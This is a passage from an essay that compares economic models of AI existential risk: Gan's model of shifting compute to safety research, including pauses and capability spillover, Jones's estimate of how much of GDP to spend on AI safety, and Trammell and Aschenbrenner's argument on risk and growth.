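The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends on the starting probability, so it isn't evidence that moving compute to safety would save the world a quarter of the time. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also tried starting probabilities of 25 percent, based on an estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety, and 5 percent. The same plan lowered these to 14 percent and 2.6 percent. It removes about half of the cumulative hazard in each case because the model assumes that safety research is equally productive in each. The 63.5 percent threshold is also the same in all three cases.

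The productivity of safety research is also an assumption. Gan chose σ to match a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75 to 40 percent. With that value, the plan lowers the probability to 51 percent. If the pause would cut it only to 50 percent, the same kind of plan would lower it to 58 percent, and if the pause would cut it to 30 percent, the plan would lower it to 43 percent. The model therefore shows what follows if safety research works, and can't be used to find out whether it does.

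If safety research were about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would lose its extra benefit, because the longer exposure to danger would cancel the extra learning. Gan also assumes in the baseline that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because a trustworthy AI system then helps align its successors. In one test where the danger continued, the probability of catastrophe stayed above 99 percent even with additional safety research.

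Finally, the model leaves out the company's finances and its rivals' reactions. It represents competition only as a 12-month limit on delay, and it assumes that the company's compute keeps growing at the same rate. A real company that served fewer customers would earn less and might buy fewer chips. Taking compute from customers would then slow capability research after all, and might leave the company behind less careful competitors.

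### How capability spillover changes the answer

In one set of calculations, Gan assumes that each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. Moving ten percentage points of compute from capability research to safety then cuts the pace of capability progress to about 92 percent, instead of 89 percent. Taking the ten points from the compute used to serve customers speeds up capability progress by about 2 percent.

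The spillover slightly raises the probability of catastrophe, from 58.1 to 58.7 percent under a fixed plan that puts 14.5 percent of compute into safety. But it also gives customers better models sooner, which makes up for some of the service they lose. A regulator who knew about the spillover could therefore shift more compute from customers to safety without exceeding the budget, lowering the probability by about another five percentage points.

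Gan's result is more favourable to methods like RLHF than many critics of spillover would expect, but it leaves out their main concern, that safety research will attract investment and help rivals. Neither effect can appear in a model of one company with a fixed supply of compute. The calculation is better evidence that funders should measure spillover. Across 13 sets of assumptions, uncertainty about how well safety research works left a regulator with a fixed plan at most 0.3 percentage points worse off when there was no spillover, compared with about 5 to 8 points for uncertainty about spillover.

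### How much a society should spend

Gan takes the safety budget as given, while Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, asks how large it should be. American policymakers value preventing a death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. If the risk comes over the next two decades, removing it could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

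These figures are upper limits, because they assume that the money removes the whole risk. Removing a tenth of a 1 percent risk would be worth $10,000 per person, or about 0.5 percent of GDP a year for 20 years. Jones's full model allows for uncertainty about how effective the spending is. In most of its scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

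One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion, more than 150 times what charities expect to spend on AI safety worldwide in 2026. Jones's argument is a good reason to spend much more than charities do, and it doesn't require an unusual moral theory or a high estimate of the risk. But it doesn't show that safety researchers could use $300 billion well, or that research would reduce the risk more than regulation or slower development.

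### When standing still is also dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, challenge the idea that slower development is safer. The world already has dangerous technologies, but many models treat stagnation as perfectly safe. Suppose a society faces a 1 percent chance of destruction every year until it develops a protective technology. Its chance of being destroyed first is 63 percent if development takes 100 years and 39 percent if it takes 50.

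As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they are willing to give up more for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth can raise the danger in the near term while reducing the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is usually above zero and may easily be high.

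Faster development reduces the cumulative hazard only if it shortens the dangerous period by a larger factor than it raises the danger per year. If society passes through that period twice as fast but the danger per year triples, the cumulative hazard rises by half. A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly objected that the argument probably fails if the danger peaks high enough. In Gan's model, moving faster doesn't reduce the step hazard, and more of it remains if people also learn less along the way.

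Gan's equations allow a direct comparison of the two views. A one-month pause at the start of the takeoff adds a state hazard of only about 0.002. It also gives safety researchers another month to learn, which removes about 0.11 from the cumulative hazard ahead, roughly 50 times what the pause adds. Near the end of the takeoff, a pause adds more hazard than it removes, because the systems are more dangerous and there is less hazard left to prevent.

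This result can change if advanced AI would end other threats, such as nuclear war and pandemics. With a 75 percent starting probability of an AI catastrophe, these threats would have to carry a hazard of about 11 percent a month to outweigh the benefit of the pause. With a starting probability of 5 percent, about 0.4 percent a month would be enough. If safety research were also only a tenth as productive, the figure would be about 0.4 percent a year, and someone worried about nuclear war could reasonably oppose the pause. Disagreement over the pause therefore depends on how dangerous advanced AI is compared with other threats, and above all on how much safety researchers would learn in the extra time.

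The models also differ on when to spend on safety. In growth models like Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, a society may shift resources towards safety as it gets richer, whereas in Gan's model resources go to safety first and to serving customers later. Gan's result is partly due to the assumptions that the danger ends after the takeoff and that a unit of customer service has the same value at every date.

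Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is a better objection to slowing all technology than to prioritising safety methods. They study the speed of technology as a whole, while a funder practising differential development changes its direction. In their model, growth lowers risk in two ways. It brings protective technology sooner, which a funder can do directly. It also makes society richer, but this lowers risk only if society then spends more on safety. In the race models, companies with more resources may spend them on speed instead.
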